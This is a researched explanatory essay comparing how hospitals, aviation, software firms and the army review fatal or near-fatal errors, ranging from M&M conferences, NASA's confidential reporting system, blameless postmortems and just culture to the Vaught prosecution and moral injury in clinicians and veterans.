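Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Mortality and Morbidity Reviews Practice Guide* (2017) recommends holding the review meeting within six weeks of the event where possible, calling the people involved "Dr X" and "nurse Y", and giving each resulting action a deadline and a named member of staff. A chair who has doubts about someone's competence should raise them with a senior leader outside the meeting, where the hospital can still judge the individual.

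American hospitals also rely on the law to protect candour at M&Ms. Most states protect doctors' reviews of each other's work, so in a malpractice suit a patient's lawyer generally cannot use what people said at the meeting, but can still get the patient's medical records. The details vary by state. In Scotland, the meetings are confidential, but a separate legal duty of candour requires the organisation to tell people when something has gone wrong and harmed them.

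Reform has been least successful at making sure that reviews lead to action. Joseph, Garrubba and Melder (2017), in *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews*, cite an earlier review that found follow-up was usually limited to writing a summary or naming someone to act. They recommend starting each meeting with a report on what staff have done since the last one.

M&Ms also miss errors that cause no harm, because a bad outcome triggers the review. Bernstein (2016) gives the example of a surgeon who forgets to prescribe treatment to prevent blood clots after an operation. The error will never come up at the conference unless the patient gets a clot, and the surgeon could repeat it many times before a patient does.

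### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation built a system for reporting the errors that M&Ms miss, though the first attempt failed. A few months after the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else to report hazards. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) promised that nobody would be disciplined for a violation that anyone involved reported within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA, the same agency that punished violations. It promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

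Six months later the FAA had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who later directed the scheme's successor. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), pilots stayed away because many believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions, supposedly done in cooperation with them. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

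The FAA turned to NASA, which was already studying human error in aviation at its Ames centre in California and had no power to punish pilots. NASA agreed to run the system as an "honest broker", and the FAA paid for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and was soon getting more than 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000. The immunity was much the same as before, so most of the difference probably came from sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA. It also helped that the main aviation organisations had agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

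In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to remove the immunity. He wanted to keep the reports anonymous but punish violations the FAA learned about in other ways. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. By his count, immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324.

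Representative John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, reviewed the blocked cases. He found that about 28% had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed, and he attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The aviation organisations accepted that some people abused the system but thought the information was worth the abuse. The two sides compromised. Since then, a report has protected only the person who files it, who must prove they filed it on time. The FAA can also still investigate and record a violation, even when it imposes no penalty.

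The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. The FAA will not fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation if they sent NASA a report within ten days of it, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Even when the waiver does not apply, the FAA may not use the report itself as evidence unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

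NASA also protects the people who file reports by keeping their identities confidential. At least two analysts read each report and can phone the person who sent it for more detail. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form. NASA stamps this strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete anything else that might identify the people involved, and finished reports often replace airport names with "ZZZ". The FAA and NASA say that no one has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

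ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. After reports that the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling pilots, ASRS sent an alert, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. ASRS reports also helped show that controllers should state an altitude to maintain when they clear a pilot for an approach, the kind of instruction that could have saved the TWA flight.

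The FAA warns researchers that NASA does not normally check whether ASRS reports are accurate, that many incidents go unreported, and that the data are poorly suited to measuring trends. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than a fifth of the reports enter the database. Pilots still speak of "NASA reports", but most now arrive through their employers. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding about 107,000 of them from their own reporting schemes. Many pilots therefore have to trust their airline as well as NASA. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes programmes in which airlines collect reports themselves and the FAA offers limited immunity.

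ASRS also does not protect people whose errors kill someone. If a report describes an accident, NASA sends it, with the name attached, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The system protects people who describe how they nearly had an accident, in the hope that fewer of them will have one.

### The blameless postmortem

Software companies borrowed some of this thinking for failures that were mostly website outages. In a 2012 essay, reposted on his blog Kitchen Soap (2013), Allspaw starts from the view that failure is inevitable in complex systems and asks what a company should do with the engineers whose actions contributed to it. Etsy asked them for a detailed account and promised not to punish them for giving it.

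Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes an account that covers what the engineers did, what effects they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and what they think happened. The questions about expectations matter most. Suppose an engineer deletes a live database, believing it to be a test copy. Reviewers who conclude that the engineer was careless have nothing more to find out, but if they ask why the live database looked like a test copy, they may find something that would have fooled the next engineer too.

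Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes a meeting in which employees build a timeline of events together, draw lessons from it, and then recommend changes. Some Etsy engineers also email the whole company to explain a mistake they made and how to avoid it. Etsy's chief executive at the time, Chad Dickerson, saw these emails as a sign that the culture had begun to sustain itself.

Google made the practice more formal and described it in a 2016 book on running large computer systems. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of that book, advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, an engineer having to step in and reverse a release, a slow recovery, and a failure of the monitoring that should have raised the alarm. Fixed triggers make the review feel less like an accusation, because nobody has to single out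 an engineer for review. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem.

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident's impact, what engineers did to limit it, its root causes and the follow-up actions. The writers have to identify what contributed to the incident without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. Each follow-up action gets an owner and goes into the system engineers use to track their other work, so a manager can see whether anyone has done it. M&Ms have often lacked this step.

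A later version of Google's *Postmortem Culture* says that, in its engineers' experience, a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. This is testimony from a company that has invested heavily in the practice. The usual triggers for a postmortem also reflect what Google runs, since they concern outages, data and repairs and do not include injuries to people.

| | M&M | ASRS | Blameless postmortem |
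|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the account | Colleagues in the department or hospital | NASA, usually by way of the airline | Colleagues, sometimes the whole company |
| What protection it has | Confidentiality, backed by law in most American states | Removal of names, a ban on using the report as evidence, and no penalty for many inadvertent violations | The employer's promise |
| Who learns from it | People who attend, especially trainees | Anyone, through alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Engineers in the company, and outsiders if it publishes the document |
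| Whether anyone tracks action | Sometimes, and often poorly | NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem but cannot order a fix | Yes, where each action has an owner, as at Google |

The protections differ most in who could take them away. Congress and the aviation organisations stopped the FAA from cancelling the pilots' immunity on its own. An engineer's protection depends on company policy, which a new manager can change. Company postmortems also lack the special legal protection that covers M&Ms, so a court may order the company to hand them over. This has mattered little after an hour's outage, but if someone had died, the engineers' frank account of what they had assumed could become evidence against the company.

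### The after-action review

All three of these reviews usually start because something went wrong or nearly did. The US Army developed its after-action review in the 1970s for combat training, and soldiers now hold one after exercises and missions of all kinds, including those that went well.

Soon after the event, the people who took part gather with a leader or trained facilitator and compare what they intended with what happened. They discuss why the two differed, then decide what to keep and what to do differently next time. The facilitator asks questions rather than lecturing. Junior soldiers can point out a commander's mistakes, and a good commander starts by admitting a few. A squad can do this in a few minutes in the field, while a large exercise may need a formal session with maps and recordings. The Army investigates suspected misconduct separately.

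Reviewing successful missions is useful because a mission can succeed through luck. A patrol that took the wrong road and met nobody made the same error as one that took the wrong road into an ambush, but only a routine review is likely to bring up the first patrol's error. When reviews are routine, being called to one also doesn't suggest that somebody is at fault, as it does when a hospital team meets only after a death. Soldiers who have gone over dozens of ordinary days together have practiced admitting small mistakes before they have to admit a serious one.

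The Scottish guide to M&Ms adopts part of this idea. It recommends choosing some cases because the care was excellent and looking at how everyday work usually goes right.

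## The case for keeping responsibility personal

A family can accept that a hospital's procedures were faulty and still want to know who will answer for the death. People who take the family's side think that anyone whose work can kill should learn to say "this was mine" to colleagues and to the people harmed. They worry that reviews aimed only at the system let people avoid saying it. They rarely want to go back to punishing every mistake.

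### What surgeons forgave

Surgeons had their own way of answering for deaths long before medicine adopted blameless review. In the 1970s Charles Bosk, a sociology graduate student, spent eighteen months with the surgeons of a teaching hospital, joining their ward rounds, operations and conferences. His book *Forgive and Remember* (1979) sorts errors by how senior surgeons reacted to them. Their reactions depended less on the harm to the patient than an outsider might expect.

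Technical errors are failures of skill, such as a badly tied stitch, and judgement errors are wrong decisions, such as operating too late. Senior surgeons expected trainees to make both kinds and forgave them, as long as the trainee owned up and did not keep repeating them. They did not forgive normative errors, Bosk's term for breaches of duty, such as hiding a problem or failing to call the senior surgeon when a patient got worse. *The Moment of Patient Safety*, an account of clinical error in Britain's National Health Service, gives bad timekeeping as another example. Surgeons reprimanded these lapses fiercely because they thought they showed bad character and reflected badly on the trainee's superiors.

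The distinction makes practical sense. A trainee with clumsy hands can improve with practice, but one who lies about a test result endangers every patient, because the senior surgeon relies on what trainees report. By this standard, Hilfiker's mistaken abortion was an error of judgement. His decision to send a woman with chest pain to wait in his office, which he called a failure of will, comes closer to a breach of duty.

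Bosk also had a category for breaches of a senior surgeon's personal rules. According to *What Constitutes a Mistake?* (2012), a student's blog post that quotes Bosk's book, how surgeons classed a mistake could depend on who the senior surgeon was, how well the ward was running and even the time of year. The people judging a trainee's character therefore had great power and few fixed rules to follow.

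At the morbidity and mortality conference, the senior surgeon publicly took the blame, even for a trainee's mistake. Bosk called this putting on the hair shirt. Russell (2025) reports in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* that colleagues shut out surgeons who refused to do it. Berlinger (2011), in *Resolving Harmful Medical Mistakes*, compares the ritual to Jewish and Christian practices of atonement. The surgeon confesses, trainees do penance through extra tasks and closer supervision, and a senior colleague grants forgiveness. She objects that the patient, the one person with a real claim to forgive, is absent.

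Confession can also be a tactic. A surgeon writing in Physician's Weekly points out that announcing "Everything is my responsibility" cuts off further criticism, and that taking the blame means little unless the surgeon can prevent the error next time.

Surgeons continued to answer mainly to one another after an early attempt to make them answer to the public failed. Codman, a Boston surgeon who wanted hospitals to follow up every patient, published the results of all 337 patients treated at his own small hospital, including 123 bad outcomes. At a public meeting in 1915, he unveiled a cartoon that showed Boston's doctors growing rich on patients who did not know whether their treatment worked. Many in the audience walked out, the local medical society asked him to resign as head of its surgical section, and most of his colleagues shunned him. Russell attributes this reaction to Codman's lack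 of tact as much as to his message.

Bosk's study covers one hospital half a century ago, and it cannot show that surgeons who admitted their errors lost fewer patients. But it helps explain why Pierluissi's team found surgeons more willing than doctors in internal medicine to identify an error explicitly.

### Learning to answer for a death

Hospitals teach responsibility partly by handing it over in stages. A surgical resident may begin by closing wounds, then perform parts of operations, and later whole ones. American training rules distinguish between a supervisor in the room, one who can be there quickly, and one who reviews the work afterwards. The senior surgeon remains responsible throughout, so residents make real decisions while someone can still catch their mistakes. In Nottingham this arrangement was formally in place but did not work in practice, because the supervisor also needed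 supervision.

Residents also learn by presenting deaths. In an essay for the literary magazine VQR, Pauline Chen recalls having to present one in her second year of surgical training. A 65-year-old man who had just had his oesophagus removed pulled out his breathing tube at night, in the corner room of a temporary intensive care unit where nobody saw him do it. Chen could not get a new tube past the swelling, so she cut an opening in his windpipe, a procedure she had done once before, on a pig, but it was too late to save him. The senior resident arrived after the death, told Chen she should have kept trying for longer, and said Chen would have to present the case.

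Chen spent the next week going over every minute. She dreamed so vividly of loosening the man's wrist restraints that she no longer knew whether she had really done it. At the conference, surgeons questioned her in growing detail until the department chief asked how she accounted for the death, and she had no answer. He then said he had talked to the staff on duty and blamed the layout of the unit, which the hospital later replaced. In Chen's case, asking one person to account for a death did not prevent the discovery of a latent condition. But the chief had reached his conclusion before the meeting, so the hospital learned nothing from the questioning, though Chen may have.

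Talking to the family takes a different skill. *Power and Disclosure in Healthcare* (Quon, Low and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on disclosure, which means telling the patient or family what went wrong. In the American programme CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution), staff meet and work through a checklist before telling the family what they know, and they go back when the investigation has found out more. Berlinger adds that doctors should not ask for forgiveness in these conversations, because a grieving family may feel pressed to give it. Training is uneven. One resident in *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* remembered learning about the law and what to say to the patient but "nothing about self-help", and another remembered no teaching on errors.

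Canadian engineers take on responsibility for their work in a ceremony before they have had a chance to fail. Herbert Haultain, an engineering professor in Toronto, wanted engineers to have an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, and Rudyard Kipling wrote one for him. Since 1925, graduates have promised in front of other engineers not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. Each receives a plain ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand.

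War veterans in a Toronto hospital hammered the early rings by hand from wrought iron. The popular legend that the first rings came from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge is false, because the bridge was made of steel. It collapsed in 1907, killing 75 workers, after its designers had underestimated its weight.

Kipling's original text includes the line "For my assured failures and derelictions, I ask pardon beforehand", so the engineers admit before they start that they will fail. Like Bosk's surgeons, they ask pardon from their peers rather than from the people who will cross the bridge. No study appears to have tested whether the ceremony makes anyone more careful.

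### Regret without fault

Chen's colleagues cleared her, but for a long time she still wondered how surgeons ever get over a death. "Moral Luck", an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, describes this kind of feeling in a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, even a passenger in his cab, because he was the one driving. Williams called this agent-regret. It differs from ordinary regret because it centres on the driver's own act, and from remorse because he did nothing wrong. The driver may also want to do something for the family, even if he owes them no compensation.

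Williams thought other people would be right to try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but would have doubts about him if he accepted this too quickly. One objection is that the feeling is irrational, since the driver and the passenger are equally innocent. Williams replied that it would be a kind of insanity never to feel this way about anything one had done.

If he is right, telling a nurse that the system caused a death may be true but give little comfort. Berlinger cites group discussions with doctors, published in 2003, in which talk of a blame-free culture did not lessen their sense of guilt. Agent-regret does not call for punishment, though. A clinician who, like the driver, wants to do something for the family can explain, apologise and help, unless the hospital keeps the clinician away from them.

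Psychologists distinguish guilt, which is about an act, from shame, which is about oneself. A doctor who feels guilty thinks "I gave the wrong drug", while one who feels ashamed thinks "I am a bad doctor". The psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues found that people prone to guilt tend to apologise and put things right, while people prone to shame tend to hide or to blame others. Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires that asked students to imagine situations, so it applies to lethal errors only by analogy.

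Medical training seems to encourage shame. In *Medical Errors and the Culture of Shame*, Ofri describes interviewing doctors about their emotions at work. Nearly all brought up an error, and many had never told anyone about it. She has described the profession's outlook as "either you are an excellent doctor or you are a failure", a line quoted in *Shame, Guilt, and Medical Error in Ann Patchett's State of Wonder*. One surgeon in *Surgeons' Experiences After Surgical Errors* lost confidence after a professor criticized them in front of others. Public questioning like Chen's can therefore teach a resident to take responsibility for an error or to hide the next one, depending on how seniors do it. *Promoting a culture of sharing the error*, a study of Japanese residents, recommends considering how far a resident has recovered before deciding to hold a conference on the case.

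### The dispute over "second victim"

Wu's term "second victim" offends some bereaved families. In *Abandon the term "second victim"*, Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues (2019) asked health workers to stop using it. Each of the four writers had lost a father or a child after medical errors. Haskell's son Lewis Blackman died in 2000 after staff failed to recognise his reaction to a drug given after surgery.

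They argue that victims bear no responsibility for what happened to them and do not have to put it right, so a clinician or hospital that takes the name "victim" implies that the harm was bad luck. They also complain that attention has gone to the wrong people. When they typed "victim of medical error" into Google, most of the results were about health workers. They still call programmes that help staff crucial. Their article ends by saying they know who the real victims are "because we arranged their funerals and buried them".

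Lawton, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting doctors who make mistakes*, replied that nearly every health worker they had met who had harmed a patient punished themselves for it. They thought the consequences, such as obsessive checking and needless tests, justified the term "second victim" until someone found a better one. They also conceded that hospitals often shut families out of investigations. Gómez-Durán, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Neglecting the "second victim" will not help harmed patients*, said the term had benefited everyone involved.

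Researchers have mostly kept the term "second victim." *The European Researchers' Network Working on Second Victim (ERNST) Policy Statement* (2024) uses a definition that, like Scott's, includes people who made no error. This makes "victim" easier to defend for a nurse who only witnessed a death, but not for the person who caused it.

Lawton and colleagues are probably right that most clinicians blame themselves, but this does not fully answer the families' objection, because a doctor can privately blame himself for years and never tell the family what happened. Clarkson and colleagues, however, offer no evidence that the term "second victim" makes clinicians less willing to tell families. Since both sides want help for staff and more openness with families, a hospital could drop the term and lose very little.

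### Where "no blame" stops

Some doctors who helped build the patient safety movement came to think it had gone too far. In 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the New England Journal of Medicine for a new balance between "no blame" and accountability. Their main example was hand-washing, which prevents infections that kill patients. Wachter writes in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that staff at most hospitals clean their hands between 30% and 70% of the times they should, even with gel dispensers everywhere. He adds that his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his paperwork but would do nothing if he didn't wash his hands for five years.

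Wachter and Pronovost call "no blame" a tool for making care safer, not a moral principle. They would penalise a clinician only under certain conditions, which *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) lists. The problem must be important, and there must be strong evidence that the safety practice works. The hospital must have taught the practice, made it easy to follow, told staff what they will be held accountable for and set up a fair way of checking compliance. If these conditions are met, penalties can range from a stern rebuke to suspension. Most of the conditions are duties of the hospital. The doctors in Nottingham could not have been penalised under them, because they had not been trained.

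Reason, whose work inspired much of the no-blame movement, thought a blanket amnesty for unsafe acts would be unfair and that staff would not believe in it. He called the alternative a just culture. The engineer and lawyer David Marx turned the idea into a scheme in which managers console people who make human errors. They coach people who engage in at-risk behaviour, which means taking a shortcut that no longer seems dangerous to the person taking it, like rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction. They punish only reckless behaviour, which is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

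Applying the scheme fairly is a separate problem. Wachter notes that many American hospitals punished nurses, who were their employees, but were reluctant to discipline doctors, who could take their patients elsewhere.

### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get Versed, a sedative prescribed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet, which found no match because it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that gave her access to more drugs and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix, and the vial's cap carried a warning about paralysis. Vaught mixed the powder, injected it and left.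 Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

Vaught admitted the error as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family. Prosecutors charged her in 2019, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, and her record could be cleared if she completed it. One of Murphey's sons had said his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to jail.

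Wachter describes a four-question version of the just culture test by the American safety experts Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard. In Vaught's case, its answer is less clear than either her supporters or the prosecutors might like.

The first is whether the person was knowingly impaired, for instance by alcohol. Nobody showed that Vaught was.

The next question is whether she consciously chose to do something unsafe. She used the override on purpose, but she testified that nurses at Vanderbilt did so every day while the hospital was having trouble with its computer systems. That would make it at-risk behaviour and a hospital-wide habit. She gave the paralysing drug unintentionally, after failing to read the label properly, which looks like human error.

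The third question, the substitution test, is whether someone with similar training and experience would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The answer depends on which step the reviewer looks at. Many of her colleagues would have used the override. Far fewer, one hopes, would have mixed a powder when they expected a liquid and missed the warning on the cap. A reviewer who knows that the patient died will find it hard to judge how easy the warning was to miss.

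The last question is about a history of unsafe acts, and the prosecutors did not rely on one.

Marx's scheme would probably call for consoling and coaching Vaught, and perhaps for keeping her from giving drugs until she had retrained. Recklessness in Tennessee law, as in Marx's scheme, requires a person to know about a risk and ignore it. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, which requires only that she failed to notice a risk she should have noticed. The law therefore punished what a just culture would treat as an error. The neglect conviction, which carried the longer possible sentence, is harder to reconcile with an error because it implies something worse than inattention.

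The European network that kept the term "second victim" wants countries to stop treating honest clinical errors as crimes. People who favour personal accountability need not defend Vaught's conviction either, because a licence hearing, an apology and a settlement are also ways of answering for a death. Their case is weaker if only the most junior person has to answer for it, and nobody at Vanderbilt except Vaught faced a criminal charge. Wachter repeats a story about Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader who asked nurses after a bad error whether they had done it on purpose. If they said no, she told them it was her fault, because she was responsible for creating safe systems.

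### Does leniency make people feel less responsible?

If leniency dulled responsibility, people who blamed the system for an error would change less afterwards than people who blamed themselves. A 1991 survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to this. They asked 254 American residents in internal medicine about their most significant mistake in the past year, and 114 replied. The patient suffered serious harm in 90% of the cases and died in 31%. Only 54% of the residents had discussed the mistake with their senior doctor, and 24% had told the patient or family.

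Residents who accepted responsibility for a mistake and discussed it were more likely to report constructive changes, such as seeking advice more often, while those who blamed overwork were less likely to. Residents who thought their hospital was judgemental reported more defensive changes, such as avoiding similar patients. These results favour accepting responsibility for errors, but not punishing people for them.

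Fewer than half of the surveyed residents replied, and they reported their own improvements at a single point in time. Conscientious residents may be more likely both to accept responsibility and to say they have changed. Most of the Nigerian residents interviewed in *Surgical residents as “second victims” following exposure to medical errors* also said an error had changed their practice, usually by making them more careful, but no one checked whether it had.

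*On the prospects for a blame-free medical culture* (Collins, Block and colleagues, 2009) gives reason to think that leniency is less dangerous than it sounds. The study drew on interviews with 163 American doctors about 66 patients who had died. The doctors blamed themselves far more readily than they blamed colleagues or the system, sometimes for decisions in which they had played little part. When they did blame the system, they did so matter-of-factly. One explained an error by saying "It was July", the month when new residents start work. Collins and colleagues argue that self-blame helps doctors learn and lets them believe they can do better next time. The doctors worked at only two teaching hospitals, but if they are typical, a softer policy is unlikely to stop clinicians from feeling responsible.

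A clinician can feel responsible for an error without ever answering to the family, and disclosure programmes are meant to change that. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began to admit errors and offer compensation, but still defended care that its own review found sound. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and the study had no comparison hospital, but it suggests that a hospital can admit fault without a surge in lawsuits. The study did not measure whether clinicians felt more or less responsible, and Quon and colleagues list long-term outcomes among the gaps in research on disclosure.

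Restorative just culture goes further than Marx's scheme. Managers ask who was hurt, what they need and who should meet that need, rather than which category a person's behaviour belongs in. The person who made the error may therefore owe the family an explanation and help preventing a repeat, even if they did nothing blameworthy. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has done most to promote the idea. Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in the Liverpool area that provides mental health and community care, adopted it in 2016.

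In 2019, Kaur and colleagues evaluated the change using staff interviews and the trust's records on costs, suspensions and absence before and after 2016. Suspensions and dismissals fell, staff reported more adverse events, and more staff felt encouraged to seek support. Sickness absence kept rising, but more slowly. Salary costs were about £4 million a year lower after adjusting for inflation and for services the trust had taken over, and the researchers estimated that the trust saved another £1 million in legal and termination costs. They attributed savings of about £2.5 million a year, roughly 1% of the trust's total costs, to the new approach.

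These numbers are weak evidence for the policy. The study covers a single trust and has no comparison group, so anything else that changed around 2016 could explain part of the result. Crediting the policy with half of the £5 million was an assumption. The researchers included Dekker, the trust's chief executive and its director of workforce, all of whom had reason to hope that the policy had worked. Suspensions also fall almost automatically when managers decide to suspend fewer people. The figures cover staff and money, not whether the families of harmed patients thought that anyone had answered to them.

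## The case that institutions cause the injury

When Jeannette Ives-Erickson told nurses that an honest error was her fault, she took some of the weight off them. An employer can also add to that weight by cutting staff or imposing a release date, ignoring a warning, and leaving a nurse or an engineer to live with the consequences. People who see institutions as the main cause think this does the deepest damage. They call it moral injury, a term that comes from clinical work with soldiers.

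### Two accounts of moral injury

For twenty years, Jonathan Shay was the only psychiatrist in a small Boston programme for badly troubled Vietnam veterans. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) defines the condition as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. All three parts are required. He took the definition from his patients' stories and from Homer's *Iliad*, in which the commander Agamemnon seizes a captive woman who was the prize of honour of Achilles, his best fighter. Agamemnon does this in front of the troops, and Shay thinks it wronged the whole army: "All people watch the trustworthiness of those who wield power over them."

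Veterans who have lost that trust come to expect harm and humiliation from everybody. They may strike first, withdraw, or lie to keep others off balance. Shay sees this as damage to character, and he rejects the old idea that a good upbringing makes character unbreakable. He sees post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as something simpler, in which the habits that kept a soldier alive continue after the danger has gone. He says that uncomplicated PTSD rarely wrecks a veteran's life, but moral injury does. On Being's *Beyond PTSD to “Moral Injury”* gives his comparison of PTSD to a shrapnel wound and moral injury to the infection that kills the soldier afterwards. This is one clinician's judgement, and his programme took the hardest cases.

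The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues at the same veterans' health system focus on the soldier's own conduct. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) lists as possible causes of moral injury doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate a person's deepest moral beliefs. This definition covers other people's wrongs, but most of the theory concerns people who condemn themselves.

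The two kinds of injury can occur together. Shay gives the example of a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. His leader has betrayed him, and he has also abandoned his friend. Shay thinks injury by leaders is easier to prevent, because an army can choose and train better leaders and support them properly. Soldiers' own acts injure them in every war, including well-led ones.

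### How an act becomes an injury

Shay heard at a military conference about a Marine sniper at Fallujah, in Iraq, whose unit was losing men to a hidden enemy sniper. The Marine found the man in his scope and saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. As the Marine understood the rules, he could lawfully fire, and he believed he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and saw the round land. Shay expects him to live with that memory for the rest of his life.

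In Litz and colleagues' theory, the harm a man in his position might suffer starts with an act that severely and abruptly contradicts what he expects of himself. He may not feel the contradiction at the time, because training, orders and comrades help soldiers make sense of killing. Some begin to struggle only at home, among people who were not there.

Once he notices the contradiction, he has to explain to himself why he fired. Litz and colleagues think he can fit the shot into a view of himself that he can bear if he blames it on a terrible situation that is now over. But if he decides he fired because of the sort of man he is, they think the shame will last, because he will see the cause as a permanent part of himself.

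A man who is ashamed of a shot he fired expects other people to condemn him, so he hides what he did and avoids them. He then never hears from a friend, a chaplain or his wife that they still accept him, and over time he grows surer that nobody could forgive him. Unwanted memories of the shot keep returning. He avoids reminders and goes numb, which isolates him further, and the cycle repeats. In the worst cases, he may drink, take reckless risks, harm himself or give up on anything going well.

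Guilt about the act itself, unlike shame, can stop the cycle early. Litz and colleagues also suggest that people who are prone to shame probably fare worse, and that people who believe wrongs can be put right probably fare better.

Under their theory, the Marine has to do two things that are hard to do at once. He should see the cause as mostly outside himself, yet to forgive himself he has to accept responsibility for the act. He can presumably do both by thinking something like "I did it, and most people in my place would have done it too". Wu's residents reported fewer improvements when they blamed overwork, which is a reason to keep the "I did it".

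Litz and colleagues offered all this as a working model, drawn from research on PTSD, shame and forgiveness. Clinical trials can test whether treatment based on it helps.

### What separates it from PTSD, burnout and second-victim distress

Moral injury is not a formal diagnosis, and one person can have several of these conditions together.

| | Usual cause | Typical feelings | Does it involve a moral wrong? |
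|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Danger of death or serious injury | Fear, constant alertness, reliving the event | Not necessarily |
| Burnout | Chronic stress at work | Exhaustion, detachment, a reduced sense of achievement | No |
| Second-victim distress | An unexpected event that harms a patient | Guilt, anxiety, doubt about one's own competence | Not necessarily |
| Moral injury from one's own act (Litz) | Doing or failing to prevent something that violates one's beliefs | Shame, self-condemnation | Yes, in the person's own eyes |
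| Moral injury from betrayal (Shay) | A leader's betrayal when the stakes are high | Anger, loss of trust | Yes, by someone in charge |

A clinician who gives the wrong drug might fit any row. If she is afraid of the ward, exhausted by her shifts, ashamed of herself and furious with the manager who ignored her complaints about staffing, she fits nearly all of them, and a hospital that offers her a counsellor has dealt with only part of the problem.

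Shay and Litz disagree about whether moral injury keeps the body on guard. Litz and colleagues found that veterans' exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with the jumpiness typical of PTSD. Shay reports that veterans whose leaders betrayed them are as physically on guard as if someone had attacked them.

### How common it is, and whose act it was

Researchers usually measure moral injury with questionnaires. The best known is the Moral Injury Events Scale, which William Nash, Litz and others published in 2013. Respondents rate how far they agree with short statements about their own acts, acts they saw and betrayal by people they trusted. Several statements combine an event with a reaction, such as being troubled by having acted against one's own values. A veteran who did something terrible and is untroubled by it therefore scores much like one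 who did nothing. A 2019 review of the research, also called *Moral Injury*, found that studies across the field had confused what happened to people with how it affected them, and the reviewers could not combine the results.

With that caution, surveys suggest that people are troubled by other people's wrongs more often than by their own. Wisco and colleagues (2017) surveyed a national sample of 564 American combat veterans. About 11% reported having violated their own morals, while 25.5% were troubled by what others had done and the same share felt betrayed. Nieuwsma and colleagues (2022) compared 618 veterans of the wars since 2001 with 2,099 health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Other people's immoral acts troubled 46% of the veterans and 51% of the health workers, while their own acts troubled 24% and 18%.

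Injury from what people did or failed to do is the rarer kind, but it may do more harm. In studies of Vietnam veterans reviewed by Litz and colleagues, those who had committed atrocities were generally worse off than those who had witnessed them. In one, veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat without killing. Another study linked suicidal behaviour more strongly to killing, or failing to prevent it, than to passive roles. In data on 1,248 Vietnam veterans, guilt seems to account for some of the link between atrocities and both PTSD and depression.

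In Wisco's sample, veterans who felt betrayed were more likely to have attempted suicide after deployment, while those who had violated their own morals were more likely to have a current mental disorder and to think about suicide. All of these studies asked people about past events, and veterans who are unwell may judge both themselves and their officers more harshly.

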